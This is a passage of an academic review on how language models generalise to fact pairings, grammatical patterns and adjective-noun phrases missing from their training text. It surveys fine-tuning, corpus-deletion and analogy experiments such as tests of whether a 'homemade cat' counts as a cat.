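The proof for separate matrices assumes that the model always attends equally to the person and the relation. It also shows only that training heads towards a point that meets the standard conditions for a minimum. When there are more than two possible answers, it remains a conjecture that this point is the actual minimum. Large language models have dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, and they begin fine-tuning with a great deal of knowledge, so the bound does not predict their scores.

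### When learning one fact changes another

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuning data contained examples of the link. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, studied links that are already in a model before fine-tuning. They inserted 10,000 different words for X in pairs of prompts such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of". For each word, they recorded the model's scores for a list of cities after the first prompt and for a list of countries after the second. They then used half of the words to fit a linear map that predicts the country scores from the city scores:

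country scores ≈ *W* · city scores + *b*

On the other half, they measured how closely the predicted scores correlated with the real ones. They also measured the map's precision, or how often its largest weights connect the right pairs, such as Paris with France. For 42 percent of the cities, the largest weight went to the correct country.

To see whether learning one fact changes the other, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the first property alone and tested it on the second:

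| Property learned | Property tested | Correlation | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country | 0.89 | 53.7% | 0.8% |
| City, in English | City, in Spanish | 0.70 | 39.1% | 0.4% |
| Value of X + 1 | Value of X + 2 | 0.93 | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Fruit of the same colour | Colour | 0.48 | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| Chief executive | Company | 0.55 | 4.3% | 1.0% |

The update carried over well only where the correlation was high and the map was precise. Arithmetic had the highest correlation, but the model never inferred the right answer, because the map mostly connects each number with itself. A model that learns "X + 1 = 5" therefore becomes more likely to complete "X + 2 =" with 5 as well. The experiments covered few kinds of property, and only the arithmetic ones had a high correlation and an imprecise map, so the pattern may not hold generally.

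Some errors are easy to trace. After learning that someone lives in Indianapolis, the model placed the person in India. The map's weight from Indianapolis was 0.15 for India and −0.05 for the United States, presumably because "Indianapolis" and "India" look alike. For Helsinki, the map correctly gave Finland the largest weight, but the model answered Sweden, which had started with a much higher probability. For Karnataka, an Indian state in the list of cities, the map gave Rwanda the largest weight, but the model still got India right, only because India is such a common answer.

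Peng and colleagues suspected that the vectors for individual words already contain many of these links. They kept a Llama model's word vectors but replaced all its layers with a simple average and one small network. They trained this network on 1,024 pairs of sentences that gave a person's city and country, then taught it the cities of 128 new people. It named the right country for 98 percent of them. When the researchers matched cities with the wrong countries, so that Shanghai went with Japan, Tokyo with France and Paris with China, accuracy fell to 23 percent.

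This may help explain why Huang and colleagues' models learned true links better than arbitrary ones. Their one-layer model can't show this difference, because its input represents each person and relation with an unrelated symbol and it starts with no information about the answers.

### Reading a property from an entity's representation

Peng and colleagues' map connects two sets of predictions. An earlier line of research looked for a linear map from the entity itself to its property. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, took the vector that a model has computed for "Miles Davis" by one of its middle layers, **s**, and the vector from which it predicts "trumpet" at the end, **o**. Many nonlinear steps lie between the two, but for some relations a simple formula approximates all of them:

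**o** ≈ β*W***s** + *b*

The researchers calculated *W* from eight examples of a relation by measuring how a small change in **s** changes **o**. The factor β corrects for *W* being too small. The researchers applied the formula to other entities and counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model, a measure they called faithfulness. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, faithfulness exceeded 60 percent for almost half of 47 relations. It was low for others, including the one linking companies to their chief executives, even though they tested only facts that the model got right.

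A map that works for every musician could also give the instrument of a musician whose instrument never appears in the training text, if that musician's vector contains the necessary information. But the test used facts the model already knew, many of them presumably from its training text, so it shows how models retrieve properties and doesn't show whether they can infer missing ones this way.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that a relation's linear map worked better the more often its entities and answers occurred together, on average, in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82. The maps were nearly perfect above an average of about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. Because these are averages over whole relations, a relation can pass the threshold even if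 some of its pairings are rare or missing.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a weaker correlation with co-occurrence (0.46) in the newer OLMo 3 7B, though they measured the quality of the maps differently. Faithfulness ranged from 7.5 percent for a person's father to 87.5 percent for a country's capital. A better predictor was how strongly the entity alone evokes the answer. They estimated this from the prompt "X is known for", which names no relation, and it correlated at 0.74 with faithfulness across 28 relations.

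They also found that faithfulness can be misleading because it considers only the first token of an answer. When asked which university a person attended, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could match the model's first token without identifying the university.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested how far such a map extends by applying each relation's map to the entities of every other relation. The map for the gender that people associate with an occupation worked about as well for the gender they associate with a university degree. The researchers concluded that the maps extract broad properties such as gender or country. They also trained a system to produce maps for new relations. It succeeded only if the new relation was very close in meaning to one it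 had seen, except in arithmetic, where it got about 96 percent right.

McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya (2025), in *Non-linear relational composition in large language models*, found two reasons why the maps generalise unevenly. The maps work better for combinations that the model retrieves accurately, and between entities with similar meanings. If the model used composition alone, combining a fixed meaning of "plays the instrument" with each entity, similarity between entities should make no difference. The effect of similarity therefore suggests that analogy contributes even where a linear map fits well.

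The most direct evidence that these maps matter for new inferences comes from Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took a relation that a model had already learned, such as the continent of a place, and assigned an arbitrary animal to each answer, such as a crab to Europe and a zebra to Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on sentences about an imaginary novel in which the emblem of Paris shows a crab. These sentences didn't mention continents. Finally, they asked the model for the emblem of Munich, which they had left out of the fine-tuning data. To answer "crab", the model has to use the previously learned fact that both cities are in Europe.

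They repeated this with 70 relations and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how well a linear classifier could read the original property, such as the continent, from the model's vectors for the entities. The classifier's performance strongly predicted accuracy on the new entities, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 across models. The model's accuracy at stating the original property was a weaker predictor, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74. Many of the relations that a model states accurately are also easy for the classifier to read, and after controlling for the classifier's performance, the correlations for the model's stated answers fell to between 0.40 and 0.58.

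A model can therefore know a property well enough to state it and still fail to infer anything from it. The errors are consistent with this. A model that assigned the zebra to Munich, for instance, was treating Munich as part of Asia. The mistaken answer matched one of the classifier's three most likely answers for that entity in 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 8.8 percent after the researchers shuffled the errors. It matched one of the model's own three most likely answers in only 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling. These results are correlations, and testing cause and effect would require making a property easier or harder to read linearly and then repeating the fine-tuning.

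## Experiments that change or delete pairings in the training text

Fine-tuning adds a few sentences to a model already trained on more text than anyone can check. Other researchers change the training text itself. They delete a pairing or alter how often it occurs, train a model on the result and compare it with a model trained on the original text. Suppose they delete every sentence that mentions both trout and gills. If the new model still completes "the trout breathes through its" correctly, it must have used other text, unless the filter missed a sentence that pairs the two.

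A failure is harder to interpret, because deleting a sentence removes the pairing along with everything else in it. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted a pair from a table of word counts, every other cell stayed in place. The deleted sentences may have been most of those that mentioned trout, which would leave the word rare, and small models handle rare words badly. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models trained on 10 or 100 million words and found that they were much less accurate on rare words than on frequent ones. A fair comparison therefore includes a model trained on text from which the same amount of material was deleted at random.

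Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a general procedure for such experiments and point out that an effect can have more than one cause. If deleting a pairing lowers accuracy from, say, 90 to 70 percent, the pairing mattered, but the model can also reach the answer another way.

### How common the entities are and how dense the examples

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied how language models learn to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model that knows each country's size can compare any two, even if no training sentence compares them. The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on about 1.1 billion tokens. Most of this was ordinary text, and between 0 and 1 percent was sentences that name the larger of two countries.

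Large countries tend to be mentioned more, so a model can often identify the larger of two countries by choosing the one with more mentions. This would fail on France and Brazil, because France is mentioned three times as often in the corpus, though Brazil has 15 times the area. At each checkpoint, the researchers therefore fitted a regression that predicted the model's choices from the two countries' mentions, their order in the question and their areas. They measured each factor's importance by how much worse the regression predicted the choices without it.

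| Comparison sentences in the text | What the model's choices depended on |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | mentions, then order until the end of training |
| 0.1% | mentions, then order, then area from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | mentions, then area within the first 1,000 steps |

The first phase was the same in every mixture, peaking at step 200 and ending by step 1,000. The correct method appeared only when comparisons exceeded a threshold somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the mixture, or between 100,000 and a million tokens.

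Besides lowering the density of comparisons, the sparser text left out most pairs of countries. At roughly 18 tokens per sentence, 100,000 tokens make about 5,500 sentences, while there are 23,220 pairs. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to vary how often the comparisons occur while keeping the same set of pairs.

The models in the main experiment could also have memorised the comparisons. As a check, Chan and colleagues trained a model on the 1 percent mixture with a fifth of the pairs withheld. Area became about as important for its choices on the withheld pairs as on the others, so the model had inferred comparisons that were missing from its training text. But that text still compared each country with some 170 others, so the model could have ranked the countries without learning any areas from the ordinary text. Because the check used only the densest mixture, it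 doesn't show whether a model near the threshold infers its answers or recalls them.

In the original 0.1 percent mixture, the most frequent country had about 6,800 times as many mentions as the least frequent. When the researchers reduced this ratio to 11, the first phase nearly disappeared and the models began to use area earlier. The same happened with questions about national income. But to even out the mentions, the researchers had to select different passages, which also changed the topics of the text.

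They then applied the regression to public checkpoints of OLMo 2, without changing its training text. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never came to rely on area. The 13-billion-parameter model did after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model did after about 400 billion tokens. A failure at 163 million parameters may therefore be a poor guide to larger models, which seem able to learn from sparser evidence.

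### Facts learned in one language and asked in another

A model can also learn a fact and still be unable to use it in a new context. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 2 million parameters on the years and cities in which invented people were born and died. The facts were written in two artificial languages, each a set of sentence templates. The languages used the same names, cities and years but shared no other words. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. They then tested whether the models could give the single-language facts in the other language.

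When tested in the language of training, the models recalled more than 99 percent of the facts. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on the training data. One reason for this variation was that the language itself could help predict the answer, much as Spanish cities appear more often in Spanish text than in German text.

Blum and colleagues tested how the balance of answers between two languages affects transfer between them by adding the same new facts to the training data in two ways. In the balanced version, every answer became equally common in both languages. In the unbalanced version, they added each new fact in the language where its answer was already more common. Transfer was worst in the unbalanced version, and balancing improved it even when no fact appeared in both languages.

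The explanation draws on a theory by Saxe and colleagues that a network learns the strongest patterns first. The model can use a correlation between language and answer to reduce its errors before it has learned anything about individual people. It then represents the two languages separately, so a fact stored in one is not available in the other. Transfer was also worse when the languages were easier to tell apart, for example when one was in capitals and the other in lower case. Training on ten times as many facts did not improve transfer, and neither did training for ten times as long.

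A model that fails this test still has the fact, because it can state it in the original language. Something similar might happen within English. If fishing magazines and biology textbooks differ in vocabulary and in the facts they mention, a model might keep separate what it learned about trout from each. Blum and colleagues did not test this, and their languages differ only in their templates. Four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters answered more consistently between English and languages that shared more of its tokens. This fits the explanation, but the researchers did not change those models' training text.

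### Withheld combinations in artificial languages

In an artificial language, researchers know every permitted combination and can withhold as many as they like. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses a language of 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence has a core of five words, one from each of five categories in a fixed order, with a word from the sixth category before or after it. There are 100,000 possible cores. The researchers trained three small transformers on 50,000 of them and tested the models on withheld cores.

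They measured how many bits a model needs to encode a sentence, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives the sentence. A model that has learned nothing needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.4 bits. One that has learned the grammar spreads its probability evenly over 2 million sentences and needs 20.9 bits. If it had also memorised exactly which cores were in the training text, only a million sentences would remain, and it would need 19.9 bits. Memorising therefore saves at most one bit per sentence on average, and it requires the model to give the withheld sentences zero probability.

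At first, the figures for trained and withheld sentences both fell towards 20.9 bits in all three models, and in the smallest model they stayed there. In the two larger models, the figures for trained sentences later fell below 20.9 bits, while those for withheld sentences rose above it. The gap was widest in the largest model, which by the end gave nearly every trained sentence a higher probability than a typical withheld one.

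Wang and colleagues describe this as memorising that destroys generalisation, but it may also be a sound conclusion from the data. If all 100,000 cores were allowed and equally common, a million random sentences would contain each core about ten times, and chance would leave out only about five cores. Half are actually missing. By Zhao's reasoning about grammar, a learner should conclude that the missing cores are forbidden. Natural text rarely gives such strong evidence, because it is far too small to contain most of the combinations that the language allows. The early stage of training may therefore be the better guide to how language models treat combinations missing from ordinary text.

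Even the early success requires only analogy, because with half the cores in the training text, the withheld ones are well within coverage.

In *Compositional Generalization in a Graph-based Model of Distributional Semantics*, Mao, Huebner and Willits (2022) found a weaker result with a sparser language. They trained models on sentences about people who preserve cucumbers with vinegar and berries with a dehydrator. Peppers appeared with the same verbs as cucumbers, but never with an instrument. To infer that people preserve peppers with vinegar, a model needs both the verb, which narrows the possible instruments to two, and the object's category, which identifies the right one.

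| | Verb alone is enough | Verb and object needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100% | 43% |
| Recurrent network | 40% | 6% |
| Graph model | 100% | 100% |

The graph model received the grammatical structure of each sentence, and its designers built it to score the verb and the object separately and multiply the scores. Its perfect score shows that the text contained enough information, but the model did not have to learn how to combine that information. The transformer had only one layer. It scored nearly 100 percent while the researchers were choosing its settings, then did much worse on ten newly generated corpora, so its 43 percent may reflect unstable training as much as an inability to generalise.

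Mao and colleagues call the task compositional, but a model could also solve it by analogy, because replacing "pepper" with "cucumber" gives the answer directly.

### Deleted pairs in image captions

An early deletion experiment on natural text used photograph captions. Nikolaus, Abdou and colleagues (*Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning*, 2019) chose 24 pairs, such as a white horse, a small plane and a man eating, and removed every training image with a caption that contained one of them. Images of other white things and other horses remained. They then had the trained models generate five captions for each withheld image and counted how often at least one contained the missing pair.

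The two captioning systems, both built on recurrent networks, succeeded for 3.0 and 6.5 percent of the images. With the pairs left in the training data, the better one reached 33.3 percent, which is still low because people often describe the same picture differently. A pair that appeared in at least one of an image's five human captions appeared in only 1.57 of them on average. The systems usually named the object correctly but left out the adjective or replaced it. For example, one described a small plane as white and green.

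Another system ranked existing captions by how well they matched an image, rather than writing new ones. With the pairs deleted from its training data, it put a caption with the right pair among its top five for 46.3 percent of the images, compared with 47.0 percent when the pairs were included. It could therefore still recognise the combinations after the deletion. The captioning systems failed mainly because they gave low probability to word sequences absent from their training text.

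Nikolaus and colleagues then trained one system on both tasks and used its ranking part to choose among its own captions. This raised the success rate from 6.5 to 13.2 percent. The rate was highest for the colours of inanimate objects, at 26 percent, and stayed at around 1 percent for sizes. What counts as small depends on the object, since a small plane is larger than a big dog. All of these systems predate today's models, but the gap between recognising a combination and producing it still matters for tests that score a model only on the words it generates.

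### Grammatical patterns removed from text

Researchers can find most instances of a grammatical pattern with a parser or a search over parts of speech, which makes such patterns easier to delete than facts. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" goes with a plural noun. They found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words and trained models with and without them. To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase above each of four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days", with scores corrected for word frequency. Random guessing would pass 6.25 percent of items.

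Accuracy was about 70 percent with the original text and 47 percent without the examples. The search for examples to delete may have missed a few, so the researchers also trained models on text in which 300 examples had a scrambled word order. These models hardly learned the scrambled pattern, so any examples left in the text probably don't explain the 47 percent.

They then looked for the evidence the models had used instead of the examples. Besides the examples, they removed either phrases like "a few days" or sentences like "five miles is a long way to go", which treat a plural quantity as a single thing. Both deletions made the models rate the missing pattern lower. So did evening out how often adjectives and numerals follow "a". Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, although they differ from the missing pattern in only one word. Randomly deleting as much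 text as the largest of these deletions did less harm. The inference therefore depended on a more abstract similarity than shared words.

Models trained on examples with many different adjectives and nouns generalised better than models trained on the same number of more repetitive examples.

In 2024, Patil and colleagues applied the method, which they called *Filtered Corpus Training*, to 15 grammatical phenomena in Wikipedia text. The filtering had little effect on the models' judgements of what is grammatical, according to the thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024). Transformers predicted text better than recurrent networks but did not generalise better to the missing patterns.

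Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for the training text that leads models to such inferences without first guessing what it would be. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training sentence counted slightly more or less. For each of the same 15 phenomena, they set aside the sentences that contained the pattern and deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. The retrained models lost between 3 and 44 percentage points more accuracy than models trained without a random selection of similar sentences, with a median of about 12.

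The influential sentences often had part of the grammatical structure in question, but shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than random ones did. Deleting sentences chosen for their shared words did less harm. The retraining text still contained the pattern itself, so the experiment shows that indirect evidence helps, but not that it is enough on its own. Testing that would require deleting both kinds of evidence and comparing the results, as Misra and Mahowald did for a single pattern.

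Other experiments found much less generalisation. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) filtered far larger corpora, of up to 5.6 billion tokens. In the models trained on the most text, deletion reduced accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four phenomena. For words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, accuracy fell from 86 to 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

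They had deliberately chosen phenomena that depend on particular sentences and often on a few particular words. Deleting every sentence in which "anymore" follows a negation probably removes most uses of the word, so the model learns little about it that it could combine with other knowledge. Misra and Mahowald's models, by contrast, still read "a", "beautiful", "five" and "days" in many other sentences. This difference may explain part of the disagreement.

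Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Oba and colleagues, who added invented words to the training text instead of deleting anything. Models learned that an invented word goes with "herself" when it appeared directly before "loves herself", but not when "helping the child" came in between.

The outcome also depends on how strict the filter is. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes filters that remove some harmless sentences to reduce the risk of missing relevant ones. They still removed only 0.22 percent of the sentences in one case and 0.067 percent in another. If a model succeeds after strict filtering, the result is more convincing, but if it fails, the cause is more likely to be the loss of other useful text.

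### Deleted facts

Sindlinger and colleagues also deleted facts, and their experiment comes closest to removing a pairing from the training text entirely. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on a general corpus, then tested both on facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten sentences. An answer counted only if the model chose it from a list under all three phrasings of the question. For every fact a model had learned, they deleted all the sentences that mentioned both entities, then trained a new model on what remained. The last row of the table follows from the others.

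| | Wikipedia | General corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 3,221 | 601 |
| Right with the original text | 20.5% | 18.8% |
| Right after deletion | 17.3% | 15.1% |
| Facts lost | 261 | 52 |
| Facts gained | about 160 | about 30 |

The small fall in accuracy is the net result of larger changes in both directions. The first Wikipedia model got about 660 of the facts right, and the model trained after the deletion got 261 of those, or 40 percent, wrong. But it also got about 160 facts right that the first model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, a model trained without most of the text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic, and can answer Prague instead.

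The model still got about 60 percent of the known facts right, but it did not necessarily infer all of them from what it knew about the two entities. The researchers also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of the entities if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. This would have removed little-known people from the training text, except where the filter missed their names. The model could then get such a person's birthplace right only by guessing from the name, which might look Polish, or by tending to choose common answers. Facts about two very common entities are a better test because the training text still contains sentences about each one separately, but the totals combine both kinds of fact.

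The filter also checked each sentence separately. If one sentence names Warsaw and the next says that the city is the capital of Poland, neither contains both names, so the filter leaves the fact in the training text.

Nadkarni and colleagues reduced the computation such experiments need by repeating only one stretch of a model's training. They started from a saved checkpoint and, in the next batch of text, replaced the documents that mentioned both entities of a fact. The co-occurrences affected what the model learned but did not fully account for it. But the checkpoint had already read a lot of text, possibly including the same facts, so a correct answer after the replacement is weaker evidence of inference than it would be in a model trained from the beginning without those documents.

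The models trained in these deletion experiments were all far smaller than current ones, and the other experiments suggest opposite effects of size. In the study of country comparisons, only the larger OLMo models learned the correct method from ordinary text. In the artificial language with 100,000 cores, the largest model was the least likely to accept a withheld combination after 128 passes over the same million sentences. Most natural text is repeated far less in training. A deletion experiment that varied model size and repetition separately could show which effect dominates.

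## Adjective-noun phrases that never occur in large corpora

Deleting a pairing from the training data and training a new model is practical only for small models. To test larger ones, researchers can look for pairings that ordinary text already lacks and ask a trained model about them. They need questions that people can answer without having seen the phrase, such as "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?" Answering this requires knowing both words, since a counterfeit watch is still a watch, but people never accept a counterfeit dollar bill as a dollar bill.

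*So-Called Non-Subsective Adjectives* (Pavlick and Callison-Burch, 2016) reports experiments in which people accepted that a fake ID is an ID, although they took a plain mention of an ID to exclude fake ones. The situation also matters, since a fake crowd of paid actors might count as a crowd more readily than one of painted dummies.

*Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) tests language models on 798 phrases that people had already rated in an earlier experiment. The phrases combine 102 nouns with 12 adjectives, leaving out combinations that make no sense. Six of the adjectives are typically privative, meaning that they take a thing out of the noun's category (artificial, counterfeit, fake, false, former and knockoff). The other six usually leave it in (homemade, illegal, multicolored, tiny, unimportant and useful). For each phrase, 12 people answered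 a question like the one in the title on a five-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes".

A search of C4, a large corpus of web text, found no instance of 180 of the phrases. C4 stands in for the models' training text, which their developers have not published. People still gave similar answers for many of the 180 phrases, and overall they disagreed about them no more than about frequent phrases. People must therefore have some way of working out the answer, which raises the question of whether language models have one too.

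### A small test with contexts

For 28 of the phrases, the researchers had two short stories that lead to opposite answers. In one story about a fake concert, a band invents a concert to claim losses on its tax return. In the other, a political party disguises a fundraiser as a concert and hires a real band. Most people say that only the second is a concert.

Each model chose among the same five answers as people, and its most probable answer counted as its response. An answer was right if it fell on the intended side of the scale, so "Unsure" was always wrong and random guessing would score 40 percent.

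| | Frequent phrases | Zero-frequency phrases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85% | 83% | 84% |
| Qwen 2 72B Instruct | 80% | 83% | 80% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| Mixtral Instruct | 80% | 75% | 73% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 70% | 42% | 59% |

The larger models did about as well as people, and most did about as well on zero-frequency phrases as on frequent ones. But only six of the 28 phrases are absent from C4, and with two stories per phrase, that leaves 12 questions. A single answer changes the score by about 8 percentage points, and ten right answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 55 and 95 percent. A story can also determine the answer without any need to interpret the phrase, as Ross and colleagues pointed out in 2025.

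### Matching the range of human answers

The larger test used all 798 phrases without stories. These often have no single correct answer because people imagine different things. The researchers first counted a model's answer as acceptable if it was within one standard deviation of the average human rating. This standard was too easy to meet. Always answering "Unsure" for the privative adjectives and "Definitely yes" for the others would have scored 88.5 percent, compared with 89.2 percent for Llama 3 70B Instruct and 94.4 percent for Qwen 2 72B Instruct.

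They therefore compared the whole distribution of human ratings with the probabilities that a model gave to the five answers, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to draw an answer from the people or from the model, and tells you only the answer. The divergence is the average information, in bits, that the answer gives you about how the coin fell. If *P* and *Q* are the two distributions, *M* is their average and *H* is entropy, it equals

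JSD = *H*(*M*) − ½*H*(*P*) − ½*H*(*Q*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answers and people's answers is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common, so lower is better. For example, if ten people say "Definitely yes" and two say "Probably yes", a model that gives "Definitely yes" a probability of 1 scores 0.09. If half the people say "Definitely yes" and half say "Definitely not", the same model scores 0.31.

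| | All phrases | Privative adjectives | Other adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 2 72B Instruct | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The best model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, had half the divergence of a uniform guess. In a regression that controlled for adjective type and human ratings, its divergence was only 0.01 higher for phrases that never occur in C4 than for the most frequent ones, a difference well within chance. This is much stronger evidence than the test with stories because it covers 180 absent phrases instead of six. The result makes it unlikely that the model was recalling individual phrases.

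Llama 3 70B Instruct, the best model on average, however, did worse than the uniform guess on privative adjectives (0.26 against 0.20). Human ratings of these phrases vary widely, so giving every answer the same probability is a reasonable approximation. The model chose "Definitely yes" too often and "Unsure" too rarely. The version without instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, did better, scoring 0.16. Nearly all of the tuned model's success therefore comes from adjectives like "tiny" and "useful", for which "Definitely yes" is almost always right.

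Ross and colleagues conclude that even the smaller models treat new and familiar phrases alike, but their results suggest a difference between model generations. Under the lenient measure, all six Llama 2 models were less accurate on zero-frequency phrases than on frequent ones, by between 3 and 19 points. Among the four Llama 3 models and Qwen 2, the largest difference was 5 points, with higher accuracy on the zero-frequency phrases. Part of the Llama 2 gap may be due to the adjectives, which differ between the zero-frequency and frequent phrases. The frequent phrases include only one with "knockoff" and none with "unimportant".

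### Homemade cats

Ross and colleagues call a model's distribution reasonably human-like if its divergence from the human distribution is below 0.25. The best model met this standard for 75.3 percent of the phrases. It did worse on phrases that people disagreed about more and on phrases where the adjective has an unusual effect.

"Homemade cat" is the clearest failure. People's ratings were evenly divided among the four answers other than "Definitely yes", presumably because most people thought of a toy. All the models except Qwen 2 72B Instruct rated it mostly "Definitely yes", and Llama 3 70B Instruct had the maximum divergence of 1.00. The models made similar mistakes with "homemade bus". (They were also more confident about artificial intelligence than people were. Most of the instruction-tuned models said it is definitely intelligence, while people tended to say "Probably yes".)

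The researchers then prompted Llama 3 70B Instruct to write 12 short stories about each phrase and to judge whether the noun applied in each story. In one, a boy and his mother sew a homemade cat out of old T-shirts, and the model classified it as probably not a cat. The divergence for "homemade cat" fell from 1.00 to 0.33. For "fake crowd", the stories included both hired fans and mannequins in winter coats, and the model classified only the fans as a crowd. The model could therefore reach a sensible answer after describing the thing in detail, even where its immediate answer was wrong.

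The stories did not help in general. The average divergence rose from 0.17 to 0.24, and the share of human-like distributions fell to 61.4 percent. For some phrases the model wrote much the same story 12 times, and for others it used a different meaning. For instance, most of its stories about a "useful heart" involved a metaphorical heart, such as the heart of a community.

### Analogy as a rival explanation

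To see how far analogy alone would go, Ross and colleagues built a program in 2025 that uses nothing else. It stores the human ratings of the 279 most frequent phrases. To answer a question about a counterfeit scarf, it goes through these steps:

1. It finds nouns similar to "scarf", such as "watch" and "purse", and in some versions also the adjective most similar to "counterfeit", such as "fake".
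2. It combines these words into phrases and keeps up to five that are in its store, starting with the most similar.
3. It averages the human ratings of those phrases and gives the result as its answer.

The program uses only the similarity between individual words, never the meaning of the whole phrase. The researchers measured this similarity with standard word vectors, with vectors from Llama 3 70B Instruct and with the distance between nouns in WordNet, and the choice of measure had little effect.

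| | Divergence on zero-frequency phrases |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.17 |
| Best analogy programs | 0.25 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.33 |

One version of the program reached 0.24. Over all 798 phrases, the program matched Llama's 0.17, but only when it could repeat the stored ratings of the frequent phrases. Its worst errors included "homemade money", with a divergence of 0.81. Nearly all the stored phrases with "homemade" name things that still belong to the noun's category, so the program predicted that homemade money is money.

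The program and the language model also failed on different phrases. In the main analysis, the program's divergence on each phrase explained only 12 percent of the variation in Llama's, though the paper's conclusion gives 16 percent. This is weaker evidence against analogy than it may seem, because a second program that stored different phrases would also fail on different phrases from the first.

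### People who reason by analogy

A program with a few hundred phrases may be a poor model of analogy, so Ross and colleagues also asked people to reason by analogy. They chose 96 phrases that people had originally agreed on and asked 143 participants whether they could think of a similar phrase whose answer they already knew. Participants who could think of one had to use it to answer the question.

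Participants found an analogy in 56.4 percent of cases, and 13 of them never found one. More than half of the analogies kept the adjective and changed the noun, but others were much more distant than any the program could produce. One participant compared a homemade lake to homemade cookies, and another compared a multicolored weapon to painted nails.

When people found an analogy, the resulting ratings were usually close to the original ones, with an average divergence of 0.16. For "homemade money" and "homemade currency", however, analogy led to very different answers, presumably because people reasoned from things like homemade cookies, which are still cookies. People who answered freely did not make this mistake, so they probably hadn't relied on such analogies. The researchers chose several difficult nouns for "homemade" on purpose, so these failures are more common in the experiment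 than they would be in ordinary phrases.

The more important result for language models is that people using analogies had a divergence of 0.14 on zero-frequency phrases, lower than Llama's 0.17 and much lower than the program's 0.25. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the human one covers a smaller selection of phrases and leaves out cases where nobody found an analogy. Some of the analogies may also depend on composition. For example, to get from "false impression" to "wrong interpretation", a person may first have to work out what a false impression is. Still, the result suggests that the program's poor score comes at least as much from its small store as from a weakness of analogy.

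The program's results support this. A version that compares only nouns had a divergence of 0.55 on zero-frequency phrases when it stored the most frequent phrases overall, and 0.25 when it stored the 23 most frequent for each adjective. The two stores were almost the same size, but the second had examples of every adjective. Adding 340 phrases from the human experiment raised accuracy under the lenient measure from 69 to 74 percent over all phrases, but lowered it from 77 to 76 percent on the zero-frequency ones.

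The program had one advantage over Llama, since its store contained people's actual ratings. Llama had to learn from text and five examples, which showed how to use the scale and included no privative adjectives. But Llama had read vastly more than 279 phrases, so its better score rules out one simple form of analogy with a small store, but not analogy based on millions of phrases.

"Homemade cat" is more informative than the averages because composition and analogy lead to different answers about whether a homemade cat is a cat. Homemade cookies are still cookies and homemade soup is still soup, so by analogy a homemade cat is still a cat. By composition it is not, because a cat is a living animal and nobody can make one at home. Llama's immediate answer matched the analogy, but after writing a story about a cat made from T-shirts, it gave the answer that matched composition. One phrase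 is weak evidence, but a larger set of such phrases would be a better test than adding more phrases about counterfeit accessories.

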